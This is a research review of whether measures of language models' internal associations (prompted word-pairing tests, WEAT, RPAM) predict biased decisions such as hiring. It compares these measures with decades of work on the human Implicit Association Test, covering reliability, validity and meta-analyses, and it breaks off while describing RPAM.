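# Do measures of a language model's internal associations predict its behaviour?

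## From an association score to a claim about behaviour

An association score measures how strongly a language model links one concept with another, such as a surname with wealth or women with the home. Researchers compute these scores mostly to study bias, and they usually want to know what the model will do when someone uses it to shortlist applicants or give advice. Nobody can test every decision a model might face, so a short test of associations that warned of biased decisions would save a lot of work. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, defend their score on these grounds, as a first indicator of a problem.

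Published results differ on whether association scores can support claims about behaviour. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, reported a strong relation between their score and what models write. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, found almost no relation between a status score and selection decisions. Much of the apparent conflict arises because studies use the same words for different measurements and use those measurements to answer different questions.

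### From text to probabilities

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every word that could come next. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers, fixed during training) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as making two additions to the vector at each position. An attention block adds information gathered from that position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward block adds the result of a further calculation on that position alone:

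new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The numbers that the model computes as it processes text are its activations, and they depend on context. The word "manager" starts from the same vector in every sentence, but a few layers later its activations differ according to whether "Julia" or "Ben" came before it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score per token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

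### What "association" means, and where the score comes from

Psychologists use "association" to mean a link between concepts in a person's mind. According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), they define implicit bias as automatic associations that differ between social groups, and measure it indirectly, most often with the implicit association test, which times how fast people sort words. Researchers disagree about what the test measures. An older view is that the result reflects an unconscious attitude that people cannot or will not state. A newer view is that it comes from statistical learning and reflects which concepts a person has encountered together.

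The newer reading applies fairly easily to language models, since they learn from text in which some names and words appear together more often than others. The older reading does not apply as easily, and Bai and colleagues themselves warn that an indirect measurement implies nothing about conscious or unconscious states, and that nobody knows how to compare scores from reaction times with scores from word choices.

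An association in a model is a statistical regularity, which researchers can measure internally or through prompts. An internal measure uses the model's word vectors, activations or next-word probabilities, so the model need not write anything. Hodel and colleagues, for example, give the model a short text containing a target word, record the probability that each word on a fixed list comes next, and rescale those probabilities to sum to one. A prompted measure uses the answers that the model writes. Bai and colleagues, for example, give the model a list of words and have it write one of two names, Julia or Ben, after each word. Outsiders who study a commercial model often have to use prompted measures because the company does not release the probabilities.

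The field's vocabulary tends to obscure this difference. Abdullah X uses "latent association" for a score based entirely on written answers, in which the model distributes 100 probability points over status outcomes for a surname, and states that the term is only a label and that the study does not cover internal representations. Bai and colleagues first called their procedure "LLM Implicit Bias". The journal version, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), renamed it the "LLM Word Association Test", which describes it better.

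A prompted score also reflects what the model learned in training about answering such questions. When Abdullah X's prompt allowed models to reply that a surname alone was not enough to go on, four of the eight always did. Three of those four had shown a clear status gap when the prompt forced an answer.

There is little firm evidence on how closely the two kinds of measure agree. Bai and colleagues compared GPT-4's prompted scores with scores from word vectors and found a correlation of 0.36 across individual prompts and 0.72 after averaging within categories. But the vectors came from a separate OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-small, so the comparison is between two models as well as two methods. We therefore can't infer from it how GPT-4's answers relate to GPT-4's internals.

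### An invented example and four terms

Suppose a firm wants a language model to recommend one of two employees, Julia or Ben, for a manager's post. A researcher gives the model seven words about the home and seven about the office and asks it to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. Julia gets six home words and one office word, and Ben gets the reverse. Bai and colleagues' formula adds the share of Julia's words that concern the home to the share of Ben's that concern the office, then subtracts one. The score is 6/7 + 6/7 − 1, or about 0.71, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no association. The question is whether this score predicts that the model will recommend Ben.

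*Correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of measurements rise and fall together. Pearson's r uses the values themselves, and Spearman's rho uses their rank order. Both sets must vary, so a correlation can't be computed from a single score of 0.71.

*Reliability* is the share of the differences between scores that would reappear if the researcher repeated the measurement. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) distinguishes between repeating the same test, rewording it without changing its meaning, and checking whether its items agree with one another. For the invented model, the researcher might swap in other women's names or reorder the list, and see whether the occupations or models that scored high the first time score high again.

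*Predictive validity* is how well a score forecasts a separately measured behaviour, called the criterion behaviour. Here the criterion is the choice of manager. *Construct validity* is how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of what it is named after, here a link between women and the home. Lin stresses that validity belongs to an interpretation of scores and is not a fixed property of the test. Validating a test on people does not make it valid for a language model, because the score could mean something different when the respondent is different.

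### Five premises

The step from "this model scores 0.71" to "this model will pass women over for management" rests on five premises:

1. The score is stable.
2. It measures the association it names.
3. It predicts the behaviour.
4. It does so on tasks unlike the measurement.
5. The cause is something lasting in the model.

Each can fail while the ones before it hold.

The score of 0.71 might be an accident of one prompt, and might fall to 0.1 if Ben were named before Julia. Lin describes similar cases from neighbouring research. In one, Oh and Demberg replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" in a set of moral dilemmas, and many of the preferences reported for GPT models reversed. Bai and colleagues guard against this by shuffling the words and averaging over several wordings. This makes the average more stable, but does not by itself show that the differences between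 scores would replicate.

Suppose the score stays at 0.71 under every wording. The women's names on the researcher's list might all be rarer than the men's, and the model might link rare names with the home, regardless of gender. The score would then be consistent, but it would reflect the rarity of the names rather than gender. Abdullah X faced this problem with Chilean surnames, because elite surnames are often uncommon, and added ten rare surnames with no status association. The elite surnames received more high-status probability than the rare ones in all eight models, so rarity alone does not explain the result. Ancestry and other cultural cues that surnames carry along with class might still contribute to it.

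Even if the model really does link women with the home, it may still judge two personnel files by years of experience and choose Julia when hers is the better file. Abdullah X found roughly this pattern. The study used 192 invented profiles for academic selection, hiring, research fellowships and legal aid, and changed only the name on each. In five of the eight models, the difference between elite and common surnames was small enough to pass a test for practical equivalence, with a preset margin of a tenth of a standard deviation. Gemini 3.6 Flash was among the five, although it had the largest association gap, 62 points out of 100. Conversely, a model with a weak association score might still discriminate when a decision leaves it little evidence to go on.

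A score that predicts a decision may predict only decisions that resemble the test. In one of Bai and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4 writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple running one workshop on weddings and one on management, and then proposes who should lead each. This is almost the same as the word-pairing test, because GPT-4 has to match two names with two words. When the researchers switched to yes-or-no questions about one person at a time, GPT-4's answers were less biased. It approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and the humanities 100% of the time. The invented model could likewise give Ben the management workshop and still rate Julia's application for the manager's post as highly as his.

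*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) provides weak evidence of the same effect. Straattaal is a Dutch street language with roots in several migrant communities. Across models and conditions, the study found a correlation of 0.58 between a word association score and direct ratings. The correlation rose to 0.67 when the association task explicitly named the language varieties and ethnic backgrounds, as the rating task always does. The paper suggests that the greater similarity of the two tasks partly explains the increase. However, the reported p-values imply only about twenty data points, so the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance.

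The last premise can fail even when the score predicts choices on many different tasks. The firm may have placed the same instruction before every prompt, telling the model to speak for a traditional family business. That instruction would produce both the word pairings and the choice of Ben, and both might disappear without it. The correlation that Bai and colleagues report between association and decision is open to a similar doubt. They had GPT-4 do the word task and then the decision task in a single prompt, so that each score would have a matching decision, as it would for each person in a psychology study. For each one-point rise in the score, the odds of a decision against the marginalised group were about 2.7 times as high. But GPT-4 had already written the pairings when it made its decision, and the decision may simply have followed from them. Running the two tasks in separate conversations,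 with the same names and words, would help to show whether the correlation holds when the pairings are not in the prompt.

Some uses of a score don't need all five premises. A firm that uses a score only as a warning can do without the second, because a wrongly named score may still predict behaviour well. The premises are also not wholly independent, since a score that predicts well must be somewhat stable. All five are needed when someone uses the score to describe what a model is like, and so how it will act in untested situations. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) lists word association, generated text and decision-making as three manifestations of implicit bias. This classification assumes much of what the premises have to establish.

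### Which items, which contexts, which models

A correlation needs many pairs of measurements, which can come from different items, contexts or models. A researcher can compare *items* within one model, to see whether the invented model recommends women least often for the occupations it links most strongly with men. Comparing *contexts* for one model shows whether the prompts that bring out the strongest link also bring out the most biased choices. If the firm is deciding which model to buy, it needs a comparison across *models*.

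Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Two models, A and B, might both recommend Ben more often as the occupation's link with men grows stronger. Suppose his share of recommendations rises from 50% to 54% in A and from 50% to 80% in B. The correlation across occupations could be close to 1 in both, because correlation does not measure how steep the rise is. If A also has the higher average association score, a buyer who picks the model with the lower score will reject A, the less biased one.

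The strong result from Hodel and colleagues is a correlation across 398 words in one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Pleasantness computed from next-word probabilities correlated at 0.73 with the pleasantness ratings that the model wrote. But most of the words had nothing to do with social groups, and a written pleasantness rating is very close to what the probabilities were used to measure. Ratings that people gave the same words in a 1986 study predicted the model's written ratings better than the probabilities did, with a correlation of 0.89.

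The odds ratio of 2.7 from Bai and colleagues formally measures a relation across contexts, since each data point is one prompt given to GPT-4. But they pooled many stereotypes, so some of the relation may come from stereotypes that score high on both tasks. In that case, the ratio would partly reflect differences between items.

Abdullah X found a correlation of 0.20 between association gap and decision gap across eight models. With so few models, the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.6 to 0.8 by the usual approximation. Nearly all the decision gaps were also close to zero, which left little variation for the score to predict. The more informative finding is that large association gaps occurred alongside very small decision gaps. A second correlation, 0.07 over 80 combinations of surname pair and model, mixes differences between items with differences between models, so it doesn't cleanly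 show whether the score predicts either.

Effect sizes also depend on the unit of analysis. Jessica (2024), in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a blog post on Bai and colleagues' preprint, points out that the size of a bias changes with whether one samples over prompts, rounds of fine-tuning or models, and that the field has no agreed standard for choosing. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to fix the unit in advance. Researchers comparing models may also need to check that the test works the same way in each before they treat a difference in scores as a difference in the thing measured. In Abdullah X's results, for example, Mistral Medium 3.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini had almost the same forced association gap, about 41 points, but when the prompt allowed them to decline, Mistral Medium 3.5 still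 inferred status from three-quarters of the elite surnames, while GPT-5.4 Mini did so for none.

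## What the implicit association test showed about indirect measures in people

Psychologists have argued over these same five premises for more than twenty years in studies of people, with the implicit association test (IAT) as the main measure. In their review of the field, *Implicit Social Cognition*, Greenwald and Lai (2020) use "implicit" to mean only "indirectly measured", which means that the researcher infers an attitude instead of asking about it.

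### Sorting words against the clock

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, built the test on the idea that people find it easier to give two things the same response when they already associate them. In their first experiment, 32 students saw words one at a time on a screen and sorted each by pressing a left or a right key as fast as they could. The test had five steps:

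1. Flower names go left and insect names go right.
2. Pleasant words go left and unpleasant words go right.
3. Both tasks alternate, so that flowers and pleasant words share the left key, and insects and unpleasant words share the right.
4. The flower and insect keys swap, so that insects go left and flowers go right.
5. Both tasks alternate again, but now insects share a key with pleasant words, and flowers with unpleasant ones.

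Most people like flowers better than insects, so step 3 should be easier than step 5. Half the students did the easy pairing first and half did the hard one first. Averaged over this test and a similar one on musical instruments and weapons, the hard pairing took 223 milliseconds longer per word when the easy pairing came first and 129 milliseconds longer when the hard one did. Because the order affects the size of the result, Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, advise researchers to vary it across participants.

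The second experiment compared groups that the researchers expected to differ. Sixteen Korean American and fifteen Japanese American students sorted Korean and Japanese surnames along with pleasant and unpleasant words. On average, each group was faster when its own surnames shared a response key with the pleasant words. This is fairly good evidence that the test detects real differences between groups.

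The evidence about individuals was weaker from the start. In the first experiment, students' scores on the flower test correlated at 0.58 with their scores on the instrument test, although liking flowers has little to do with liking instruments. The average correlation between an IAT score and a questionnaire about the same objects was only 0.19. Students' scores apparently differed partly because of how they handled this kind of task. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz acknowledged this, and added that the students may have differed too little in their liking for flowers to produce a higher correlation with the questionnaires. These correlations are rough because the experiment had only 32 students.

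Sorting speed also depends on things other than association. People sort members of an unfamiliar category slowly, which can make them appear to dislike it. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues therefore recommend against using the test on unfamiliar categories. People can also fake a result by slowing down in one of the combined tasks. According to Greenwald and Lai, few people think of this unprompted, but most can do it easily once someone explains how.

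### The D score

A difference in milliseconds is hard to compare between people, because those who respond slowly in general tend to show larger differences. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, addressed this by scaling each person's difference by the variability of that person's own response times:

D = (mean time in one combined task − mean time in the other) / standard deviation of the person's times across both tasks

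Suppose a woman takes an IAT on gender and careers. She averages 700 milliseconds when "female" shares a key with "family", and 850 when "female" shares a key with "career". If the standard deviation of her times is 300 milliseconds, her D score is (850 − 700)/300, or 0.5. A man who averages 1,400 and 1,700 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 600, also scores 0.5, although his raw difference is twice as large.

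The standard test now has seven blocks, four of which are combined tasks. The scoring procedure calculates D separately for the earlier and later pairs of combined blocks, then averages the two. It also adds a time penalty for errors and drops any response slower than ten seconds. It excludes people who answer more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds, since they are almost certainly pressing keys without reading.

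Researchers usually read a D score of zero as no preference, but critics dispute this. Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that the true neutral point on the race test lies about half a standard deviation above zero. If so, the usual scoring overstates the share of people who prefer White to Black by about 30%. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues defend the zero point with a meta-analysis of 36 studies, based on a theory about how associations fit together. On this theory, women who identify strongly as women will link themselves with family to the extent that they link women with family. In a sample that links women equally with family and career, identifying as a woman should therefore be unrelated to linking oneself with family. When Cvencek and colleagues plotted such correlations against average scores, the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as it should if a score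 of zero means that the two associations are equally strong. The result is impressive, but it depends on the theory and concerns group averages, so it does not show that someone who scores zero will treat two applicants alike.

A large group average is also weak evidence about differences between individuals. Among 732,881 people who took the race IAT online, the average preference for White people was 0.86 standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.31 on a direct question. But if everyone had the same strong preference, the average would be large and scores could not predict who discriminates more. Scores can predict that only if the differences between people's scores are real and at least partly lasting.

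### Consistent within a session, less so between sessions

Researchers check the reliability of the IAT in two main ways. To measure *internal consistency*, they split the trials from one session into parts, score each part and see how well the scores agree. To measure *test–retest reliability*, they give people the test again on another occasion and correlate the two sets of scores. Greenwald and Lai pooled the published estimates and found averages of 0.80 for internal consistency (from 257 estimates) and 0.50 for test–retest reliability (from 58).

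A test can be consistent within a session without being stable between sessions, because anything that affects a whole session makes its parts agree. A participant may be tired, or may have found a way to make the hard pairing easier. This will affect the odd-numbered and even-numbered trials alike, so the two halves will give similar scores, but it may be gone a week later. If the variance (a statistical measure of spread) between people's scores in one session were 100 units, then on the average figures about 50 would reappear in another session. Another 30 would be consistent within the session but would not reappear, and the remaining 20 would be noise from trial to trial.

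The 30 units seem to come from the particular session rather than from changes in people's attitudes. Greenwald and Lai found that retest correlations over the longest intervals in their data were about as high as those over two days or less. If attitudes were drifting, the correlations should have fallen as the intervals grew.

In *Temporal Stability of Implicit and Explicit Measures*, Gawronski, Morrison and colleagues (2017) tested the same people repeatedly on self-concept, racial attitudes and political attitudes. Scores on indirect measures correlated over time at 0.54 on average, compared with 0.75 for questionnaires on the same topics, although the two kinds of measure had comparable internal consistency. The gap was much wider in *A multi-faceted approach to the study of the relationship between self-esteem and the self-prioritization effect*, where scores on a self-esteem IAT correlated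 at only 0.30 between two sessions, compared with 0.86 for a standard self-esteem questionnaire.

Most other indirect measures are no more reliable than the standard IAT. Greenwald and Lai report an internal consistency of 0.76 and a retest correlation of 0.25 for the single-category IAT, which measures associations with one group instead of comparing two. The internal consistency is close to the standard test's, but the retest correlation is lower.

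A retest reliability of 0.50 is adequate for comparing groups or for estimating a correlation in a large sample, but not for judging an individual. If scores are normally distributed and someone scores one standard deviation above average, the best estimate of their long-run score is half a standard deviation above average. The 95% range runs from about half a standard deviation below average to one and a half above, so one test can't establish that this person is above average.

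### Attempts to get a steadier score

The simplest remedy is to repeat the test and average the results, as doctors do with blood pressure. If the repetitions are equivalent, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k tests:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single test has a reliability of r = 0.50, averaging two tests raises it to 0.67, four to 0.80 and eight to 0.89. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues also report 0.89 for the average of eight IATs that the same people took over two years. This suggests that the test measures something stable, but that a single session measures it poorly. However, eight sessions take a lot of time, and averaging them also preserves any lasting personal difference unrelated to attitudes, such as general skill at switching between tasks.

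Researchers have also tried to get more information from a single session by modelling how people respond. The diffusion model treats each key press as the moment when accumulating evidence reaches a threshold, which lets it separate how cautious someone is from how easily they can sort the word. Another model uses errors rather than response times to estimate how often a response came from an activated association, from knowing the right answer or from a guess. If the ordinary D score mixes these processes, the part that reflects association might be more stable than the full score.

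Error-based models have so far not worked well for measuring evaluative associations, the part that matters most. In *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*, Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023) fitted two such models to six datasets covering 2,036 people who had each taken the race IAT twice. The parameters for answering accurately were reasonably stable. Those for evaluative associations were only modestly reliable within a session and had poor stability between sessions. The researchers say that the associations may depend on context, or may be stable but noisily measured, and their data do not show which.

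*Robust within-session modulations of IAT scores may reveal novel dynamics of rapid change* (2023) modelled response times directly. Over 60 trials people got faster, especially when Black was paired with good and White with bad, so the IAT score shrank during the session. An ordinary score averages over a starting level, a rate of learning and a final level, so two people can get the same score from different combinations of the three. Modelling these quantities separately describes a session better, but it does not by itself show whether any of them would be the same for a given person a month later, which is what matters for reliability. In 2021, Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues did not consider any alternative scoring method an established improvement on D.

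Statistical correction for noise estimates how stable an attitude would look if the test were free of noise, but it does not make any individual's score more accurate. Cunningham, Preacher and Banaji (2001), in *Implicit attitude measures*, gave people three indirect measures of racial attitudes on four occasions, two weeks apart. The attitudes looked more stable once the researchers had corrected for inconsistency between items.

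### Three meta-analyses of behaviour

Three large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have estimated how well IAT scores predict behaviour. Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009) covered 122 research reports on topics that included self-injury, drug use, consumer choices and personal relations as well as prejudice. Oswald and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting ethnic and racial discrimination*, kept to the subject of their title. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2019), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, likewise restricted theirs to behaviour between social groups. Greenwald and Lai put the three sets of results side by side:

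| Meta-analysis | Behaviour covered | Samples | People | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues | Many domains | 184 | 14,900 | 0.27 |
| Oswald and colleagues | Ethnic and racial discrimination | 86 | 17,470 | 0.14 |
| Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues | Behaviour towards stigmatised groups | 253 | 36,071 | 0.10 |

Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues thought the IAT was especially useful on socially sensitive topics, where questionnaires predicted behaviour poorly. Oswald and colleagues concluded instead that it is a poor predictor of who will discriminate, no better than questionnaires.

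The difference in topics explains only a small part of the gap. People have little reason to hide which soft drink or party they prefer, and in the 2009 data scores predicted behaviour better on such topics. But when Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek compared the two meta-analyses on race alone in a 2015 reply, the estimates still differed, at 0.24 for the 2009 analysis and 0.15 for the 2013 one. They attributed most of this difference to the rules for including results. The 2009 analysis kept correlations that theory or its authors expected to be positive, while the 2013 analysis also included a substantial minority that there was no theoretical reason to expect.

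Leaving out results that nobody predicted makes sense if the aim is to test a theory, but it lets researchers decide afterwards what the theory predicted. The broader rule is closer to the situation of an employer or a court that wants to know what a score implies about behaviour that no theorist considered. For that purpose, the lower estimates seem more relevant.

Greenwald and Lai add that early researchers may have been more reluctant to publish null results, and that later meta-analysts may have searched more thoroughly for studies of different kinds. They caution against reading the falling estimates as a sign that the relation itself is weakening.

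A correlation of 0.10 is small. If scores and behaviour are both normally distributed, about 53% of people in the top half of IAT scores are also in the top half for discriminatory behaviour, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.27, the figure is about 59%. Unreliable measurement explains only part of this weakness. If the IAT and the behavioural measure each had a reliability of 0.50, an observed correlation of 0.10 would imply a correlation of 0.20 between error-free versions of the measures.

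Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argued in the same reply that effects of this size can still matter to society, because they may apply to many people at once or to the same person repeatedly. This is a fair point about total harm, if the association contributes to the behaviour, but it doesn't help anyone predict which of two managers will discriminate.

### Matching the measure to the behaviour

The results behind the averages in the table vary a good deal, and the *correspondence principle* explains some of this variation. Ajzen and Fishbein proposed the principle in a 1977 review of research on whether attitudes predict behaviour. It holds that an attitude measure predicts a behaviour best when it matches the behaviour on four elements: action, target, context and time. In their example, which Greenwald and Lai quote, a researcher who wants to predict whether people will attend next Sunday's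 service at their own church should ask how they feel about attending that service. A question about religion in general would match only the broad subject.

By this standard, the race IAT is a poor match for most of the behaviour it has been used to predict. Its target is broad, Black people compared with White people, and it specifies no action, context or time. A decision about whether to interview a particular applicant on a particular day is specific in all four respects. Ajzen and Fishbein would have expected a questionnaire this general to correlate weakly with such a decision too.

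The meta-analyses give this some support. In both the 2009 analysis and that of Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, correlations were higher where the test and the behaviour corresponded more closely. In all three meta-analyses, they were also higher when the behaviour involved the same comparison as the test. The race IAT compares Black with White, so it should predict the difference between someone's ratings of a Black and a White candidate better than their rating of the Black candidate alone, which also depends on how generously they rate everybody.

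Nock and colleagues (2010) used a narrower IAT to measure how strongly people associated themselves with death or suicide. The score predicted the odds of a suicide attempt over the following six months. This test is about the person taking it, and the association it measures is close to the act itself. Even so, Greenwald and Lai warn against using the score to predict whether an individual will attempt suicide, because a single test is too unreliable.

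Gawronski (2019) argues in *Six Lessons for a Cogent Science of Implicit Bias and Its Criticism* that an IAT and a questionnaire must also correspond in content before a difference between them can be interpreted. If an IAT on Black and White faces disagrees with a questionnaire about welfare policy, the reason may be that they cover different subjects.

Defenders of the IAT have often used the principle to explain low correlations, and the explanation is reasonable. But if each behaviour needs its own closely matched test, a single general score can't substitute for measures of a whole range of behaviours.

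Greenwald and Lai report that none of the meta-analyses that compared spontaneous behaviour, such as how far away someone sits, with deliberate behaviour, such as a vote or a verdict, found that the IAT predicted the spontaneous kind better. Many psychologists had expected it to. IAT scores did predict behaviour better on topics where they also correlated more strongly with what people said about themselves. This is a problem for anyone who values the test mainly as a way of finding out what people will not say.

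### Changing the score

A correlation between test scores and behaviour does not show that the association causes the behaviour. Greenwald and Lai list three possible explanations: the association may produce the behaviour directly, the same upbringing and surroundings may produce both, or the association may bring certain thoughts to mind, which then influence a conscious decision. They see no empirical basis for choosing between these explanations. An experiment that changed people's associations and then observed their behaviour would help.

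Changing the score briefly was fairly easy, but making the change last was much harder. Lai and colleagues (2016) tested eight brief exercises that had reduced preference for White on the race IAT. Among 6,321 participants, none of the exercises still had an effect after a delay of between one and a few days. More than 90% of earlier studies had measured the change only within a single session, so they could not show whether it lasted. The few lasting changes on record followed longer experience. For instance, White students whose university had randomly assigned them a Black roommate showed less preference for White after a semester.

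*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai et al., 2019) pooled 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Many procedures shifted scores on indirect measures, though usually by less than 0.3 standard deviations. The procedures changed behaviour very little, and the shifts in scores did not explain the changes in behaviour.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that the associations have no effect on behaviour, although critics often cite it for that claim. If the whole correlation of 0.10 were causal, a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in the score would change behaviour by 0.03 standard deviations, and a single experiment would need about 35,000 people to have a good chance of detecting that. An experiment would therefore be expected to find almost no change in behaviour whether or not the association is a cause. It is much clearer that an organisation whose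 staff's IAT scores fall after a short exercise has no grounds for expecting them to behave differently. One gender-bias programme for university departments raised the staff's self-reported motivation to promote equality, but a follow-up found no significant increase in the hiring of women.

### Schimmack's criticism and the replies

The harshest criticism of the IAT is Schimmack's argument that it and questionnaires do not measure two different attitudes. *No Discriminant Validity of Implicit and Explicit Prejudice Measures* (Schimmack, 2019) re-examines a study by Cunningham, Preacher and Banaji that used three indirect measures and one questionnaire. They had found that the indirect measures correlated substantially with one another and formed a single factor, which they took as a sign of the measures' quality. Schimmack found stable attitudes in the same study, but no evidence that the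 indirect measures captured a different attitude from the questionnaire. He thinks all four measured ordinary prejudice, and did so poorly.

The dispute is hard to settle because a low correlation between the IAT and questionnaires could mean either that people have two attitudes or that they have one and each method adds a lot of its own error. The flower and instrument tests of 1998 correlated with each other far more than with questionnaires on the same subjects, which shows that the IAT can add a good deal of its own error. The best way to separate attitude from method is to use several indirect measures and several questionnaires. Cunningham, Preacher and Banaji used only one questionnaire, so their data give only limited evidence about a distinct explicit attitude.

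Schimmack has the stronger case on unconscious prejudice. Greenwald and Lai describe an experiment in which Hahn and colleagues (2014) asked people to predict their results on five IATs before taking them. The predictions were accurate enough to suggest some awareness of the associations. Gawronski, who defends research on implicit bias against much of the recent scepticism, also finds no evidence that people are unaware of the content of their biases. These findings matter little to researchers who use "implicit" only to mean "indirectly measured". Those researchers still have to show that the indirect score adds something to a questionnaire, and the 2009 and 2013 meta-analyses disagree about whether it does for discrimination.

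Defenders have also answered the complaint about low retest reliability. Jost (2019), in *The IAT Is Dead, Long Live the IAT*, accepts that reliability is modest, that social context affects scores and that no clear cutoff separates biased from unbiased people. But he objects to the critics' standard, which he thinks they borrow from intelligence tests and clinical diagnosis. By contrast, Machery (2021), in *Anomalies in implicit attitudes research*, regards the problems with validity, reliability, prediction and causation as persistent anomalies that cast doubt on the concept of implicit bias.

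Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham (2021) replied to Schimmack that attitude researchers overwhelmingly see attitudes as arising from the interaction of person and situation. This position is related to the "bias of crowds" theory, which attributes most of the systematic variation in scores to situations. If that is right, low stability is not a defect. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, cited passages in which leading IAT researchers had treated implicit attitudes as characteristics of people. He also noted that the Project Implicit website gives visitors feedback on their individual scores, which would be hard to justify if a score reflected only the situation. Jost's objection is reasonable for studies of groups, which don't need to diagnose individuals. But telling a visitor that they have a moderate preference for one race is a claim about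 an individual, and a single test with a retest reliability of 0.50 can't support it.

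## How associations are measured in language models

The IAT infers the strength of an association from how long people take to press a key. A language model does about the same amount of computation for every token it produces, so researchers can learn little about its associations from its speed. They have instead measured angles between word vectors, next-word probabilities, written answers and activations. Papers call all of these measurements associations, although they have different units.

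### Word vectors

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), modelled on the Implicit Association Test (IAT). WEAT is an internal measure that takes as inputs four lists of words and a word embedding, a table that gives each word one fixed vector. Two lists contain targets, such as men's and women's first names, and the other two contain attributes, such as career words and family words. The paper used the GloVe embedding, which gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. GloVe's developers had trained it on 840 billion tokens of web text, and each vector has 300 numbers.

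WEAT measures the closeness of two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For a target word w and attribute lists A and B, the association is:

s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B

If "John" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the career words and 0.18 with the family words, its association is 0.12. The effect size d then compares the two target lists, X and Y:

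d = (mean s over X − mean s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y

Suppose the names John and Paul have associations of 0.12 and 0.08, and Amy and Joan have −0.05 and −0.07. The men's names average 0.10 and the women's −0.06, a difference of 0.16. The sample standard deviation of the four associations is 0.094, so d is about 1.7. Psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 a large effect.

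Dividing every association by ten makes John's 0.012 and Amy's −0.005. The difference and the standard deviation also shrink by a factor of ten, so d is still 1.7. A large d therefore means that the two lists barely overlap, but the gap between them can be small and the associations weak. The value of d can never exceed 2. With only four words and the sample standard deviation, the maximum is 1.73, so the invented example is close to it.

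Adding 0.20 to every association doesn't change d either, but Amy and Joan would then have associations of 0.15 and 0.13 and would be closer to the career words than to the family words. A positive d shows only that the men's names lean further towards careers than the women's names do. Caliskan and colleagues found a d of 1.21 when they compared young and old people's names on pleasant and unpleasant words, but the old people's names could still be closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones.

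To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the researchers redivide the target words into two lists of equal size in every possible way and count how often the new lists differ by more than the original ones. With eight names in each list, there are 12,870 divisions. The four names in the example allow only six, which is too few to rule out chance even though d is close to its maximum.

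Caliskan and colleagues ran ten such tests with word lists from earlier studies of people, and all ten came out in the expected direction. For flowers and insects, d was 1.50, compared with 1.35 in the original IAT experiment. For men's and women's names with career and family words, d was 1.81, compared with 0.72 among about 39,000 people who took the test online. Caliskan and colleagues warn that the two kinds of effect size have different interpretations. The standard deviation in WEAT describes variation between words, whereas in a study of people it describes variation between people, so the larger d does not mean that the embedding is more than twice as biased as the people. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

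A related procedure from the same paper gives each word its own score, which is the word's association divided by the standard deviation of its cosines with all the attribute words. These scores can be correlated with other facts about the words, which is not possible with a single d for two whole lists. Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupation words and found a correlation of 0.90 between an occupation's association with women and the percentage of its workers who were women in US employment statistics.

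WEAT needs one fixed vector per word, so researchers can't apply it directly to activations, which change with context. In 2019, May and colleagues adapted the test by placing the words in short sentences and comparing the sentences' vectors. Guo and Caliskan introduced a version for context-dependent vectors in 2021, and Wolfe and Caliskan introduced one in 2022 that scores how pleasant a word is in a given context. These tests are now mainly of historical interest for this report, because many recent studies of text-generating models use probabilities or written answers instead.

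### Next-word probabilities

The Relative Probability Association Metric (RPAM) of Hodel and colleagues is an internal measure that replaces the cosine with the probability that a model continues a text with a given word. The researcher puts a target word such as "man" into a fixed template, which then reads "These words are associated: man and". RPAM keeps only the model's raw scores z for the attribute words and applies the softmax function to those:

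p(v, t) = exp(z(v, t)) / sum of exp(z(u, t)) over all attribute words u

Here t is the target word and v is one of the attribute words. The result is v's share of the total probability given to the attribute words.

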